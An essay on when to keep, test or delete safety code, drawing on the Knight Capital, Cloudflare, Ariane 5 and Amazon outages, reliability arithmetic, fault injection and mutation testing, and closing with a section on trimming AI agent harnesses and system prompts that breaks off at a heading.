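Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have prevented the accident, so the case is good evidence for removing unused functions, but not for removing safety code. Power Peg was an old trading feature with a safeguard inside it, and the danger arose when somebody disabled the safeguard but left the feature in place. Aircraft manufacturers could keep such deactivated code only if they showed that nothing would switch it on by accident.

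The router also had no check that compared the orders going out with those coming in. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop trading. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. In an earlier safety review, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

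### A shutdown switch at Cloudflare

At Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies, a real safeguard caused the harm. On 5 December 2025, customers who account for about 28 per cent of that traffic went offline for around 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) published its account the same day.

Its engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed security hole in React, a popular tool for building websites. This meant enlarging the buffer that holds each request for inspection, but an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. They didn't need the testing tool at the time and it had no effect on customers, so they turned it off with a *killswitch*, which can disable a misbehaving rule across the whole network within seconds.

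The killswitch had worked in several earlier incidents, but nobody had ever used it on a rule of the type "execute", which runs a further set of rules. The fault looked roughly like this:

```python
if not switched_off(rule):
    rule.execute = run_further_rules(rule)

# later, for every rule
if rule.action == "execute":
    rule.execute.results = collect_results()   # fails if skipped
```

The killswitch correctly skipped the further rules. The last line then tried to store their results in an object that didn't exist, and customers' websites returned errors. The mistake had been in the code for many years. Line coverage might not have exposed it, because tests could have run every line without switching off an "execute" rule. A newer version of the software, written in Rust, did not have the mistake. Cloudflare says that languages with strong type systems prevent this kind of mistake.

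The outage is a reason to test the switch on every type of rule, but a weak reason to remove it. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) defends killswitches on the grounds that every system eventually does something unexpected, and operators then need ways to change it while it is running. Google's red button, for example, ended the worst of its June outage.

Cloudflare kept the switch but changed how it would release such settings. In its recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025), the company promised to introduce all configuration changes in stages and to review and test how its systems fail. Staged release would probably have confined this outage to a small part of the network. It also slows down a tool whose main advantage is speed, although Cloudflare says it rarely needs to make a change almost instantly.

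### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The engineers had left out a guard to save processor time and kept a function the rocket didn't need, so both sides of the argument about minimalism can cite the accident.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the software that measured the rocket's position and movement. The software failed when a number related to horizontal speed was too large for it to convert into a whole number. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and added guards for four. They left the other three unguarded because they wanted to use at most 80 per cent of the computer's capacity, and because they reasoned that those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

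Ariane 4 already used the software, and the variable that failed had stayed within range on every flight of that rocket. Horizontal speed built up five times faster on Ariane 5, and the variable went out of range on the first flight. The companies involved had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the software's requirements, and the source code did not explain why three variables, including this one, had no guard.

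The calculation was part of a function that aligned the instruments before launch and was useless after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the crew could quickly restart a countdown interrupted in its last seconds, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need this feature, but engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software, presumably because they thought it unwise to change code that worked well.

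The error handler then caused the loss of the rocket. Its specification required the unit to shut down after any error so that an identical backup could take over. This is reasonable for a random hardware fault, but the backup ran the same software and had already failed a twentieth of a second earlier. As the main unit shut down, it sent diagnostic data to the flight computer, which treated the data as real measurements and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

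Either switching off the leftover alignment function at lift-off or adding the missing guard would have prevented the failure. The Board recommended that no software function run in flight unless needed, and that sensors keep sending their best available data after an error. It also found that a ground test with a simulated Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the fault.

### Amazon's case against fallbacks

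Amazon goes further than recommending better tests and almost never uses fallbacks, a kind of safety code, in systems that run on many machines. The engineer Jacob Gabrielson explains why in an article for AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business.

Fallbacks rarely run, and tests seldom recreate the conditions in which they do. For example, a program might use a second way of obtaining memory when the usual one fails. A test can fake that failure, but in a real one the whole machine would probably be short of memory, and the second method would have to work despite the shortage.

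Faults in fallbacks therefore stay hidden, often for months or years, until the people who wrote the code have forgotten how it works. dotat.at's *Modes Considered Harmful* (2006), first written for an internal Amazon blog, describes a program that saves messages to disk only when it can't send them. By the time it has to save one, the disk may be nearly full, or somebody may have deleted a settings file.

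Fallbacks also tend to add work when something has already gone wrong. Even logging detailed error messages, which is normally harmless, can slow or crash a program if many errors suddenly occur.

The reason a system doesn't use its fallback every day usually applies during a failure too. If writing to disk or querying a database directly is too slow on a normal day, it is unlikely to be fast enough when something else has broken.

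Gabrielson illustrates this with an outage of Amazon's shopping website in about 2001. The site had begun to show shipping speeds for every product, but its database couldn't supply them fast enough, so engineers gave each web server a *cache*, a store of recent answers. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time.

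The months of success meant little because isolated cache failures would have made the fallback look reliable without testing what happened when all the caches failed at once. Suppose there are 100 servers, each receiving 100 requests a second, and the caches answer 95 per cent of them. The database receives the other 500 requests a second. If one cache fails, the database receives 595, which it may well be able to handle. If all of them fail, it receives 10,000, or 20 times its normal load.

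The overloaded database locked up and took down the entire website. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, so they stopped worldwide too. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages with no shipping speeds.

This argument is persuasive for fallbacks that send extra work to a shared resource, but weaker as a general rule. Gabrielson relies on Amazon's experience and does not say how many fallbacks worked. He also accepts that fallbacks may be reasonable on a single machine, where a mistake affects fewer people. The fallback in `delete_file`, for example, puts no load on anyone else.

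### Failover, data sent in advance and constant work

Where possible, Gabrielson prefers to make the normal path more reliable or to report the error and let the caller try again. Amazon also has three ways to provide a backup without a path that runs only in emergencies.

*Failover* repeats an operation on another copy of the same resource, whereas a fallback uses a different method. To turn a fallback into failover, a service has to run both methods all the time and treat both answers as equally good, for instance by choosing between them at random. A fault in either method then shows up during normal operation. But identical copies can share a fault, as they did on Ariane 5, so failover protects much better against a broken machine than against a mistake in the software that every machine runs.

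Another method is to deliver data before anyone needs it. Programs on Amazon's rented servers need temporary credentials to use other services. Amazon sends these to each server in advance, and they stay valid for many hours. If delivery fails, the programs keep using the credentials they have, which gives engineers time to fix the problem.

MacCárthaigh's *Standing on the shoulders of giants* describes the third method, *constant work*, in which a system does the same amount of work whether or not anything has gone wrong. Its main example is Route 53, an Amazon service that directs internet traffic away from failed servers. The obvious design, sending an update whenever a server fails, could require millions of updates at once during a power cut, just when the system is under most strain.

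Route 53 constantly distributes the status of every server. A machine that runs only ten checks might still report 10,000 results every few seconds, 9,990 of them dummy entries. Other machines combine the reports into a table of fixed size and send it to the servers that direct traffic, which consult it for every request. If thousands of servers fail, many entries change from "healthy" to "unhealthy", but the table stays the same size and the same code reads it. Each new table also corrects any error in the last one, so Route 53 needs no separate repair routine.

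The same idea can improve smaller programs. The program that saved unsent messages could save every message before sending it. The disk-writing code would then run all day, so a full disk would show up before the network failed. `delete_file` could put every deletion on a list, and a regular job could work through it, leaving locked files for the next round. That would remove the separate fallback but delay ordinary deletions.

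These designs achieve what Kellogg recommends, because the failure can still happen but no longer needs a separate, rarely used code path. MacCárthaigh accepts, however, that they can be wasteful, as when a site runs 100 web servers all night but needs that many only at its peak. When a fallback is essential, Gabrielson advises using it in production as often as possible.

### Guards that simply stop

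Amazon's argument is about code that tries to deliver a result in another way. The less a safeguard does, the less the argument applies to it. The table compares the kinds of safety code discussed so far.

| Safeguard | How often it runs | Extra work during a failure | What the argument supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Rarely | Often a lot | Replacing it, or using it all the time |
| Retry | Rarely | A lot, if many callers retry at once | Limits, pauses and an alarm when retries increase |
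| Error handler that logs | Rarely | Little, unless errors flood in | A limit on logging |
| Shutdown switch | Rarely | Usually none | Regular tests on everything it can switch off |
| Guard that refuses | Its condition on every call, its refusal rarely | Almost none | A test that it refuses |

The refusal in `delete_file` may contain a fault, so the points about rare use and hidden faults still partly apply. But it is a single line that stops the operation, so little in it can break and it puts no load on anything else. The question of why the program doesn't use the alternative every day is also easy to answer, because a program that refused every deletion would be useless.

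Gabrielson's example supports this distinction. His sample program checks whether it has obtained the memory it needs, and exits if it hasn't. He accepts the exit but rejects an elaborate fallback that finds memory another way, and he calls failing fast a good strategy when a program is in an unanticipated state. Deleting the check because "Amazon avoids fallbacks" would contradict his advice.

Stopping is safe only if the system can safely stay stopped. If `delete_file` refuses a request, the file remains, and somebody can delete it later. A rocket can't pause while engineers investigate, so the shutdown on Ariane 5 led to the loss of the rocket. Cloudflare, like Google, plans to make some of its services fail open. An engineer deciding whether to keep a guard therefore has to consider what happens after it stops the operation.

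### What accidents can't show about frequency

These accidents are a selected sample, like the failure reports that Yuan and colleagues studied. About as many of them came from missing protection as from code that engineers kept, but the similar counts don't show whether deleting safety code is a mistake more often than keeping it.

Successes are particularly hard to count. The fuses in Chicago repeatedly stopped a dangerous fault, and the physicist recognised this only after patients elsewhere had died. Cloudflare says its killswitch had helped on "a number of occasions" but doesn't give the number. The Ariane inquiry notes that reviews in a programme of that size deal with "literally thousands of problems and potential failures", and no accident report describes those problems.

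Smaller failures can also go unreported. Leveson and Turner found that fear of lawsuits and lost business made details of serious engineering mistakes hard to obtain. The SEC's order on Knight mentions in passing an earlier loss of almost $7.5 million, which occurred when a trading desk kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test after the market opened on Monday. A fair count of what safeguards cost would include this loss, because it came from testing one.

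Famous accidents may be unusual. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents up to 1993 came from errors in the requirements, such as omissions and badly handled conditions, and that the Therac-25 was rare in involving coding errors. Ariane 5 better fits the more common pattern, since its software did what the specification required.

A company that records every deletion could measure how often removing safety code leads to incidents and how often keeping it does. Google and Meta, which have automated clean-up systems, could take all the error handlers and guards they removed in a given year and count the later incidents that code would have prevented. They would also need to count the incidents caused by similar code they kept. For rarely needed safeguards, they would have to follow both groups for many years.

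## Deciding which safeguards to keep and how often to test them

An engineer who has to approve or reject a deletion this week can't wait years for that kind of record. They have to estimate how often demands arise, how much harm the safeguard prevents, how likely it is to work and how much it costs to keep. Rough estimates are often enough, and when they aren't, the arithmetic shows which one needs more work.

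### Benefit and cost

A safeguard's expected benefit per year is

```
benefit = D × L × P
```

where *D* is the average number of demands a year, *L* is the loss the safeguard avoids when it works, and *P* is the probability that it works when a demand arrives. The safeguard is worth keeping if this exceeds its yearly cost. The cost includes maintenance, tests, false alarms, and any damage the safeguard does when it misfires, as when the HDFS handler shut down every storage machine. *L* counts only the harm that nothing else would have stopped. If backups would recover nine tenths of the records that a bad path deletes, the guard in `delete_file` gets credit for the last tenth and for the trouble of restoring the rest.

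For most guards in ordinary code, it is easy to decide whether to keep them. Suppose the guard in `delete_file` costs $500 a year, including the cost of occasionally refusing a legitimate deletion, and a deletion outside the workspace would cost $500,000. If the guard nearly always works, it pays for itself as long as `delete_file` receives a path outside the workspace more than once every thousand years on average.

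Expensive safeguards are harder to judge. A company might keep a standby site, a second set of servers that takes over if its main data centre fails. It expects to need the standby once in 20 years, and a failure without one would cost $20 million. A standby that always worked would therefore be worth $1 million a year. Upkeep costs $700,000 a year, so the standby looks like a good investment, but only if it works when the main site fails.

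### How reliability falls between tests

A *dormant failure* is a fault in a safeguard that stays unnoticed until a test or a demand. At the standby site, it might be an expired certificate or a password that somebody changed only at the main site. Let λ be the rate of such failures and *T* the time between tests. If each test finds and repairs every fault, the site works just after a test, and the probability that it has broken by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λt). Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, average this over the interval to get the safeguard's average unavailability, *U*:

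```
U = (1/T) × ∫ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt, from 0 to T
  = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)
```

When λT is small, 1 − e^(−λt) is close to λt, which rises linearly from zero to λT, so its average is about λT/2. A fault is about equally likely to appear at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

Suppose the standby site develops a dormant failure once every five years on average, so λ is 0.2 a year. With yearly tests, the exact formula gives an unavailability of 0.094, close to the 0.1 given by the approximation λT/2. Over five years without a test, the exact formula gives 0.368, while the approximation gives 0.5, which is much too high.

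The approximation comes from IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems such as those that shut down chemical plants. The standard calls these periodic checks *proof tests*. Its full formula, in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), also includes the time that repairs take. A related standard for the process industry, IEC 61511, requires plants to set the frequency of proof tests by this kind of calculation, according to Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?*

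The formula is meant for rare demands. *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK safety regulator HSE, limits it to systems with at most one demand a year and gives the rule of thumb that *D* × *T* should be far below one. Otherwise, faults would often come to light during a demand, before the next test. For the standby site, *D* × *T* is 0.05 with yearly tests and 0.25 with tests every five years.

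Software needs a further adjustment. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* points out that the standard's average is meant mainly for hardware, which breaks over time. Code doesn't wear out, so its λ is the rate at which changes around it stop it working, such as a library upgrade or the edit that disabled the stopping check at Knight Capital. A constant probability of failure on each demand better describes faults that are there from the start, like the one in Cloudflare's killswitch. If a built-in fault would defeat the standby on one demand in five, *P* would be 0.8 × 0.906, or about 0.73, however often the company repeated a test that missed the fault.

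A second copy of a safeguard can make up for infrequent tests, but only if the copies fail independently. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a system with three sensors, two of which must work. If one failure in ten disables all three together, these shared failures account for about 87 per cent of the system's unavailability. Two copies of the same program share most of their faults, as Ariane 5's primary and backup units did.

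### The standby site with and without tests

Each full test of the standby costs $50,000. The table assumes that a test finds every fault and that engineers repair it at once.

| Time between tests | Works when needed | Yearly benefit | Upkeep and tests | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 97.5% | $975,000 | $900,000 | $75,000 |
| 9 months | 92.9% | $929,000 | $767,000 | $162,000 |
| 1 year | 90.6% | $906,000 | $750,000 | $156,000 |
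| 2 years | 82.4% | $824,000 | $725,000 | $99,000 |
| 5 years without a test | 63.2% | $632,000 | $700,000 | −$68,000 |

The company should keep the standby if it tests it every year. If it won't test the standby for five years, it would do better on average to close it. People who want to delete untested handlers are therefore right in a case like this, although the company would gain more by paying for the test. The best interval is about nine months, but a year is nearly as good, so there is little point in calculating the interval precisely.

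The accounts would show none of this. The chance of a year with no demand is e^(−0.05), or about 95 per cent. In such a year, the $750,000 spent on keeping and testing a standby looks wasted, and a company that closed its standby appears to have saved that money. Even over ten years, there is a 61 per cent chance of no demand.

The tests can look as wasteful as the safeguards they check, because about 82 per cent of the yearly tests would find nothing wrong. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a component so reliable that it would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one. A manager who looks only at test results could easily cancel the tests for the same reason that engineers delete error handlers.

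### Uncertain rates and very large losses

The failure rate of 0.05 a year is an estimate, so it helps to calculate how low the rate would have to be before the standby stopped being worthwhile. With yearly tests, that threshold is $750,000 / ($20 million × 0.906), or about one failure in 24 years. This is close enough to the estimate of one in 20 that a small error could change the decision. By the rule of three, the company would need about 72 years without a demand to show that the true rate is below the threshold. Its own records are too short to show this, so it has to use those of many similar data centres.

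If the estimates disagree, the right figure is their average, weighted by how plausible each one is. Suppose the engineers think there is a 90 per cent chance that the rate is 0.01 a year and a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.41, because the building may have a serious electrical fault. The average is still 0.05, so they should keep the standby. If they used only the most likely rate, they would value the standby at $181,000 a year and close it.

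The dormant failure rate, λ, matters less when tests are frequent. With yearly tests, λ would have to exceed three times the estimate before the standby cost more than it saved. Each test also provides evidence about λ, while years without a demand provide very little.

Very large losses can dominate the calculation. Suppose one data centre failure in a hundred would cost $1 billion because it also destroyed customers' records. Such a failure would happen once in 2,000 years, but it would raise the average loss per failure from $20 million to $29.8 million. The standby would then be worth about $942,000 a year even without a test for five years, and the company should keep it in either case. The decision depends on whether the worst case is one failure in a hundred or one in a thousand, and nobody is likely to have good data on that.

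Expected value also treats a small chance of ruin as equivalent to a modest yearly bill. A company with $15 million in the bank could not survive a $20 million loss, so it should be willing to pay more than $1 million a year to avoid one. When people could die, engineers often start with a limit on how often the harm may occur and work back to the test interval. If the company could accept an unprotected failure only once in 1,000 years, the standby could be unavailable at most 2% of the time, which requires a test about every ten weeks.

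The formula also assumes, often wrongly, that demands are no more likely to arrive when the safeguard is broken than when it works. The error handler in `delete_file` writes to a log, and if the log is on the same disk as the file, the handler will tend to fail when a disk fault triggers it. *P* should be the probability that the safeguard works under the conditions of a real demand.

### Tests that check only part of a safeguard

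*Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) describes the assumption that a proof test reveals every hidden failure as "overly optimistic" for many applications. A realistic test would often require deliberately disturbing the plant, which may be impractical or dangerous.

HSE illustrates the effect with a shutdown valve that gets a full test only every four years. Hidden faults arise at a rate of 0.016 a year, so the valve's average unavailability is 0.032. Moving the valve part of the way every three months detects faults that account for 0.009 of the yearly rate, which lowers the average unavailability to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests couldn't lower it below 0.014, because the other faults could still go undetected for up to four years, until the next full test.

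The same thing could happen at the standby site. If the yearly test could detect only half of the faults, and nobody checked for the others for five years, the standby would work on about 75 per cent of demands, and its benefit would only just match its cost. A team choosing how to test a safeguard should therefore ask which faults each method would miss, as well as how often it can run the test.

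### Unit tests and fault injection

A unit test can make an operation fail artificially and check what the handler does. This one tests the error handler in `delete_file`:

```python
def test_disk_fault():
    with pretend_failure(remove, OSError):
        with expect_error(OSError):       # the caller must find out
            delete_file("workspace/report.txt")
    assert "report.txt" in read_log()     # and so must the engineers
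```

The test fails if somebody deletes either `log_failure` or the `raise` after it. It is quick enough to run on every change, so a dormant failure of this kind lasts hours instead of years. But the disk is healthy during the test, so the test can't reveal that the log is stored on the disk that will fail.

Many projects lack even these tests. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (Lima, Rocha and colleagues, 2021) examined 27 established Java libraries. Depending on the library, the tests reached between two and 73 per cent of the error handlers.

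*Fault injection* means causing a failure on purpose to see how a system handles it. A unit test with a fake error is a small example, but the method can also cover a whole program. SQLite, a small database engine that runs inside other programs, has systematic tests of this kind. One of them works roughly like this:

```python
n = 1
while True:
    make_memory_request_fail(n)     # the nth request is refused
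    run_operation()
    check_response()
    if not failure_triggered():     # the operation made fewer than n requests
        break
    n = n + 1
```

The database's developers use a test loop that makes the first request for memory fail, then the second, and so on until the whole operation finishes without a failure. This way, they don't have to guess which request might fail. They run the loop twice, once with a single failure each time and once with every later request failing too. They do the same with disk errors, and then check the database for damage. They also simulate power cuts, and sometimes add another fault while the program is recovering from the first.

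A person still has to choose which kinds of fault to test. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* based its mix on 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects. This is better than inventing faults, although people can report only those they notice. The choice matters because a test that only makes tools crash can make agents look more dependable than they are. In Mazumder and Lia's experiment, agents succeeded in about nine runs out of ten when a tool failed outright, but in fewer than five out of ten when it returned bad data.

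An agent can also pass a test without handling the fault. *SSCBench* (2026) observes that after a tool returns a false result, later calls may reveal the truth in time, too late, or not at all. Two runs with the same fault and outcome can therefore provide very different evidence about the agent.

An injected error may also differ from the real event. Gabrielson gives the example of a machine short of memory in the Amazon Builders' Library article *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*. Even if engineers create a real shortage, he writes, they still have to time it to coincide with the fallback.

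### Causing failures in production

Some teams inject faults into the live system, a practice called *chaos engineering*. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes its purpose as checking that production systems tolerate realistic failures. For the standby site, this would mean disconnecting the main data centre on a quiet morning and letting customers use the standby. This would test the standby with the actual passwords, certificates and traffic, which a copy of the system may not reproduce.

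Testing a safeguard can itself cause harm, as Knight's disaster recovery test did, so a live test should start with a small share of users and have a quick way to stop. Some safeguards are unsuitable for live testing, such as the guard in `delete_file`, because a customer's records could be deleted if the guard failed.

A small exercise may also miss the failures that matter most. Gabrielson says that simulating a cache failure would not have exposed the fault behind the outage of Amazon's shopping website. Keeping an exercise small makes it safer, but it also makes it harder to find faults that appear only when many machines fail together.

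### Using the rare path for ordinary work

The company could also follow Amazon's approach of using a backup all the time, by sending a tenth of its customers to the standby site every day. Gabrielson describes a similar option for retries. A program can send the same request to several servers from the start and use the first answer, instead of waiting for one to fail. The extra requests add load every day, but that load doesn't increase during an outage.

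A standby system that handles a tenth of the traffic may still fail under all of it, so the company would also need to test it occasionally at full load.

A guard that refuses can't handle ordinary requests this way, because refusing them would defeat the purpose of the program. But engineers can send it artificial requests. Once an hour, a script could call `delete_file` on a dummy file just outside the workspace and raise an alarm if the file disappears. If the guard developed 0.2 faults a year and the script detected all of them, the average unavailability would fall to about one in 88,000. In practice, the faults that the script can't detect would matter far more. For instance, it might never try a path that reaches the outside folder through a link.

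### SQLite's ALWAYS and NEVER

Some checks guard against events that the programmers believe are impossible, so no test can trigger them. These checks prevent a project from reaching full *branch coverage*, which requires tests to make every condition come out both true and false. The easiest way to reach 100 per cent is to delete the checks.

SQLite has full branch coverage of its core and keeps such checks anyway. Its developers mark them with two macros, short names that the compiler replaces with other code. A check might look like this:

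```c
if( NEVER(page == NULL) ) return ERROR;
```

The macros have a different meaning in each of three versions of the program:

| Version | `ALWAYS(X)` | `NEVER(X)` |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Gives the real value of X | Gives the real value of X |
| Ordinary tests | Stops the program if X is false | Stops the program if X is true |
| Coverage measurement | Is fixed as true | Is fixed as false |

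If a test makes `page` null, the program stops at once, and the developers learn that an event they thought impossible can happen. In the coverage version, the condition is a constant, so the compiler produces no branch and the coverage report has no gap. The released program checks the real value and returns an error if `page` is null. All the tests must give the same results in all three versions. Another test can confirm that a released copy contains the working checks.

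SQLite's developers use the `ALWAYS` and `NEVER` macros for beliefs that they can't prove, or that a later change could make false. When they have a proof, they use an ordinary `assert`, which they switch off in the released program because the assertions make it about three times slower. SQLite's guide to the macros warns that the code behind them is untested, so it should be very simple, such as a single `return`. A comment in the source code, which zmiklank (2024) quotes on the project's forum, says that the checks make the program "ductile" instead of "brittle".

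Programmers can record their belief that an event is impossible, use tests to look for a counterexample, and keep a one-line defence in case there is one. This is better than either handling every imaginable event or deleting checks for "scenarios that can't happen". HBase's handler marked "Will never happen" expressed the same kind of belief, but in a comment, which tests could not check.

SQLite's experience also shows the danger of rewarding coverage alone. Its developers found that pursuing full coverage discourages defensive code. Code without those defences is more vulnerable to *fuzzers*, programs that feed it huge numbers of strange or malformed inputs. After a powerful fuzzer appeared in 2014, fuzzers found many problems in SQLite for a time, and the project now spends most of its testing time on fuzzing. Full coverage is probably not worth the effort for a typical application, according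 to the developers, but the macros can still be useful without it.

### Mutation testing

Coverage shows that a test ran a guard, but not that the test would fail if the guard were removed. *Mutation testing* checks this directly. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as deleting a statement, and runs the tests. The change is caught if any test fails and survives if they all pass. A debloater runs nearly the same loop, but when the tests pass without a guard, it leaves the guard out, whereas someone doing mutation testing investigates why no test failed.

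Suppose `delete_file` has two tests, one that deletes an ordinary file and one that tries a path outside the workspace. If the mutation testing tool removes the code that refuses such paths, the second test fails. If it removes the call to `log_failure`, both tests pass, so someone needs to write a test for a disk fault. Both tests also pass if it removes the call to `eject_tape`, but that call is dead code, so no test of a real failure could catch its removal. A change that passes every test can therefore mean either a missing test or useless code, and an engineer has to find out which.

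In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) tested a program he had written to check published results against the files that are supposed to support them. He disabled each of the 112 statements that could reject bad input, one at a time, and for 75 of them every test still passed. The tests included 16 tampered examples he had made specifically to show that the program could reject bad input, but these detected only ten of the 112 changes.

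Hill then fixed four faults he had found by hand and added tests for them, but the number of original refusals that the tests protected stayed at 37. Writing a test for each unprotected refusal raised the overall score from about a third to 94 per cent, and later to 100 per cent. The rise is partly guaranteed, since he wrote the tests to catch those deletions, and one programmer's measurements of his own program are weak evidence of how common the problem is. But the result is a clear warning that tests for past bugs may leave most other guards unprotected.

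Larger projects do better. Lima and colleagues made 12,331 changes to error-handling code in the 27 libraries they studied, and the libraries' tests caught 68 per cent of them. The hardest changes to detect included deleting the statement that raises an error and deleting clean-up code that runs whether or not an error occurs. The tests ran most of the clean-up code, but in the median library they caught only 59 per cent of the deletions of that code.

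Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, gave a language model a description of an earlier privacy fault. The model put similar faults into other parts of the code, then wrote tests that passed on the original code and failed on the altered version. Of the 571 tests this produced, 277 ran no new lines of code, although each caught a fault that no existing test could. A team that kept only tests that increased line coverage would have discarded those 277. Engineers accepted 73 per cent of the tests they reviewed, but considered only 36 per cent relevant to privacy.

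Running every test for every possible change takes a long time. A faster version empties whole functions. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) describes replacing a function that returns true or false with one that always returns true, then with one that always returns false. If `delete_file` had only the test for an ordinary file, that test would catch an `inside_workspace` that always returned false, because nothing would get deleted, but it would miss one that always returned true and so allowed every path. This version needs far fewer runs, but it can miss a single deleted check inside a longer function.

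Mutation testing can't find a guard that nobody wrote, since there is nothing to delete. It also doesn't show that an existing guard is adequate. Hill cites a study of 357 real faults in which 17 per cent didn't correspond to any of the artificial changes that mutation testing makes. Hill's own measuring tools reported success seven times when they had measured nothing, and one of them gave a perfect score. Before trusting such a tool, an engineer should check that the tests pass on the original program and fail when a well-tested guard is removed.

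### Reviewing a proposed deletion

A review of a proposed deletion can be short:

1. Name the event that the code handles, and find out whether it can still occur. If the program's structure rules it out, delete the code and skip the remaining steps.
2. Trigger the event in a safe copy of the system. If the safeguard fails, its present benefit is close to zero, and the choice is between repairing, replacing and deleting it.
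3. Estimate *D*, *L*, *P* and the yearly cost, with a range for each. Somebody other than the person who gains from the saving should estimate the loss.
4. Calculate the demand rate at which the safeguard would just pay for itself, and decide whether the true rate could plausibly be higher.
5. Choose one of the four outcomes below, and record the reason next to the code or in the commit.

| Outcome | When to choose it | Example |
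|---|---|---|
| Keep | The benefit exceeds the cost over most of the plausible range, and somebody will run the tests | The guard in `delete_file`, with a test that it refuses |
| Delete | The event can't happen, or the cost exceeds the benefit even on pessimistic estimates | `eject_tape` |
| Replace with something simpler | The event can happen, but the present response is too elaborate to trust | A fallback for locked files that becomes a clear error message |
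| Make it run often | The system can't simply stop, so it needs an alternative that works | The standby site, with a tenth of the traffic every day |

A safeguard can also be replaced with a simpler one, an option that is easy to overlook when the discussion is only about keeping or deleting it. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* recommends testing the paths a program takes after a failure and making them much simpler than the normal path. A simpler response may prevent less of the loss, but it can still have the greater expected benefit if it is much more likely to work.

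If the range of estimates could support either keeping or deleting a safeguard, the choice should depend on how much each mistake would cost. Keeping the standby site unnecessarily for another year costs $750,000, while closing it just before a failure costs $20 million. That difference may justify keeping a doubtful safeguard for another year to test it and collect better figures, but it doesn't justify keeping every such safeguard forever.

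An engineer who wants to delete a safeguard should first submit the deletion without changing the tests, so that the reviewer can see which ones fail. Each failing test covers behaviour that somebody once thought worth protecting, and the engineer should explain why that behaviour no longer matters before removing the test. If nothing fails, the reviewer has learned only that no test covers the safeguard, which is not a reason to delete it.

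## Simplifying the harness of an AI agent

In an AI agent's harness, many safeguards are sentences in a prompt, so no unit test fails when somebody deletes one. Developers also have good reasons to delete parts of a harness regularly, because each new model makes some parts unnecessary and leaving them in can make the agent worse.

### Why harnesses shrink

In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), the engineer Lance Martin describes a harness as a set of assumptions about what the model can't do on its own. These assumptions go out of date as models improve, so he recommends that developers keep asking, "what can I stop doing?"

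One of his examples concerns the *context window*, the text a model can take in at once, including the conversation so far and the results of tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end long tasks early as its window filled up, so Anthropic's engineers added resets to the harness to clear it. Opus 4.5 didn't stop early, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight".

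An outdated part can also make a model perform worse. Many harnesses pass the full result of every tool call to the model, even when the model needs only one column of a large table. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 filter the results itself, the model's accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 45.3 to 61.6 per cent. Earlier models struggled to play the game Pokémon FireRed even with extra tools, but Anthropic reports that Fable 5 finished it from screenshots alone, without maps or navigation aids.

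Developers at other companies have had similar experiences. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents at 12 organisations. One said that the fallbacks their team had written for a weaker model "turned into shackles" once the model became stronger.

### What Anthropic removed from Claude Code

A *system prompt* contains the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reported that, for newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, the company had removed over 80 per cent of the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

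Some of the old rules were too strict. One passage limited code comments to one short line and banned planning documents unless the user asked for them. The new prompt contains an instruction to match the style of the surrounding code. Anthropic also removed repeated instructions and examples of how to use tools. It moved detailed guidance on code review and verification into *skills*, files that the model opens when a task seems to need them.

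In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), team member Cat Wu said that when testing such changes, the team mainly optimises for capability, meaning whether Claude makes the right decisions, fixes the bugs and passes the tests. The team is also building tests for behaviour that annoys users, such as finishing two parts out of five and asking whether to continue. Wu said that these tests don't cover everything and that the team isn't completely confident that a given change to the prompt is an improvement. Only the newest models get the short prompt, and older ones keep the full version.

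Anthropic gives neither the scores nor the number of tasks behind "no measurable loss", so readers can't tell how small a loss the tests could detect. If there were 500 tasks and the old and new prompts each had a pass rate of about 80 per cent, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about five percentage points, and a real loss of two or three points could easily go unnoticed.

Anthropic's public account also doesn't show whether it removed any safeguards, such as a rule about deleting files. Anthropic says it once needed strong rules to avoid worst cases "such as deleting files" and has since been able to delete many of these constraints, but the old passage it quotes is about comments and planning documents. Willison complains that Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's prompts, so he has to intercept them to read them.

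### Advice to other developers

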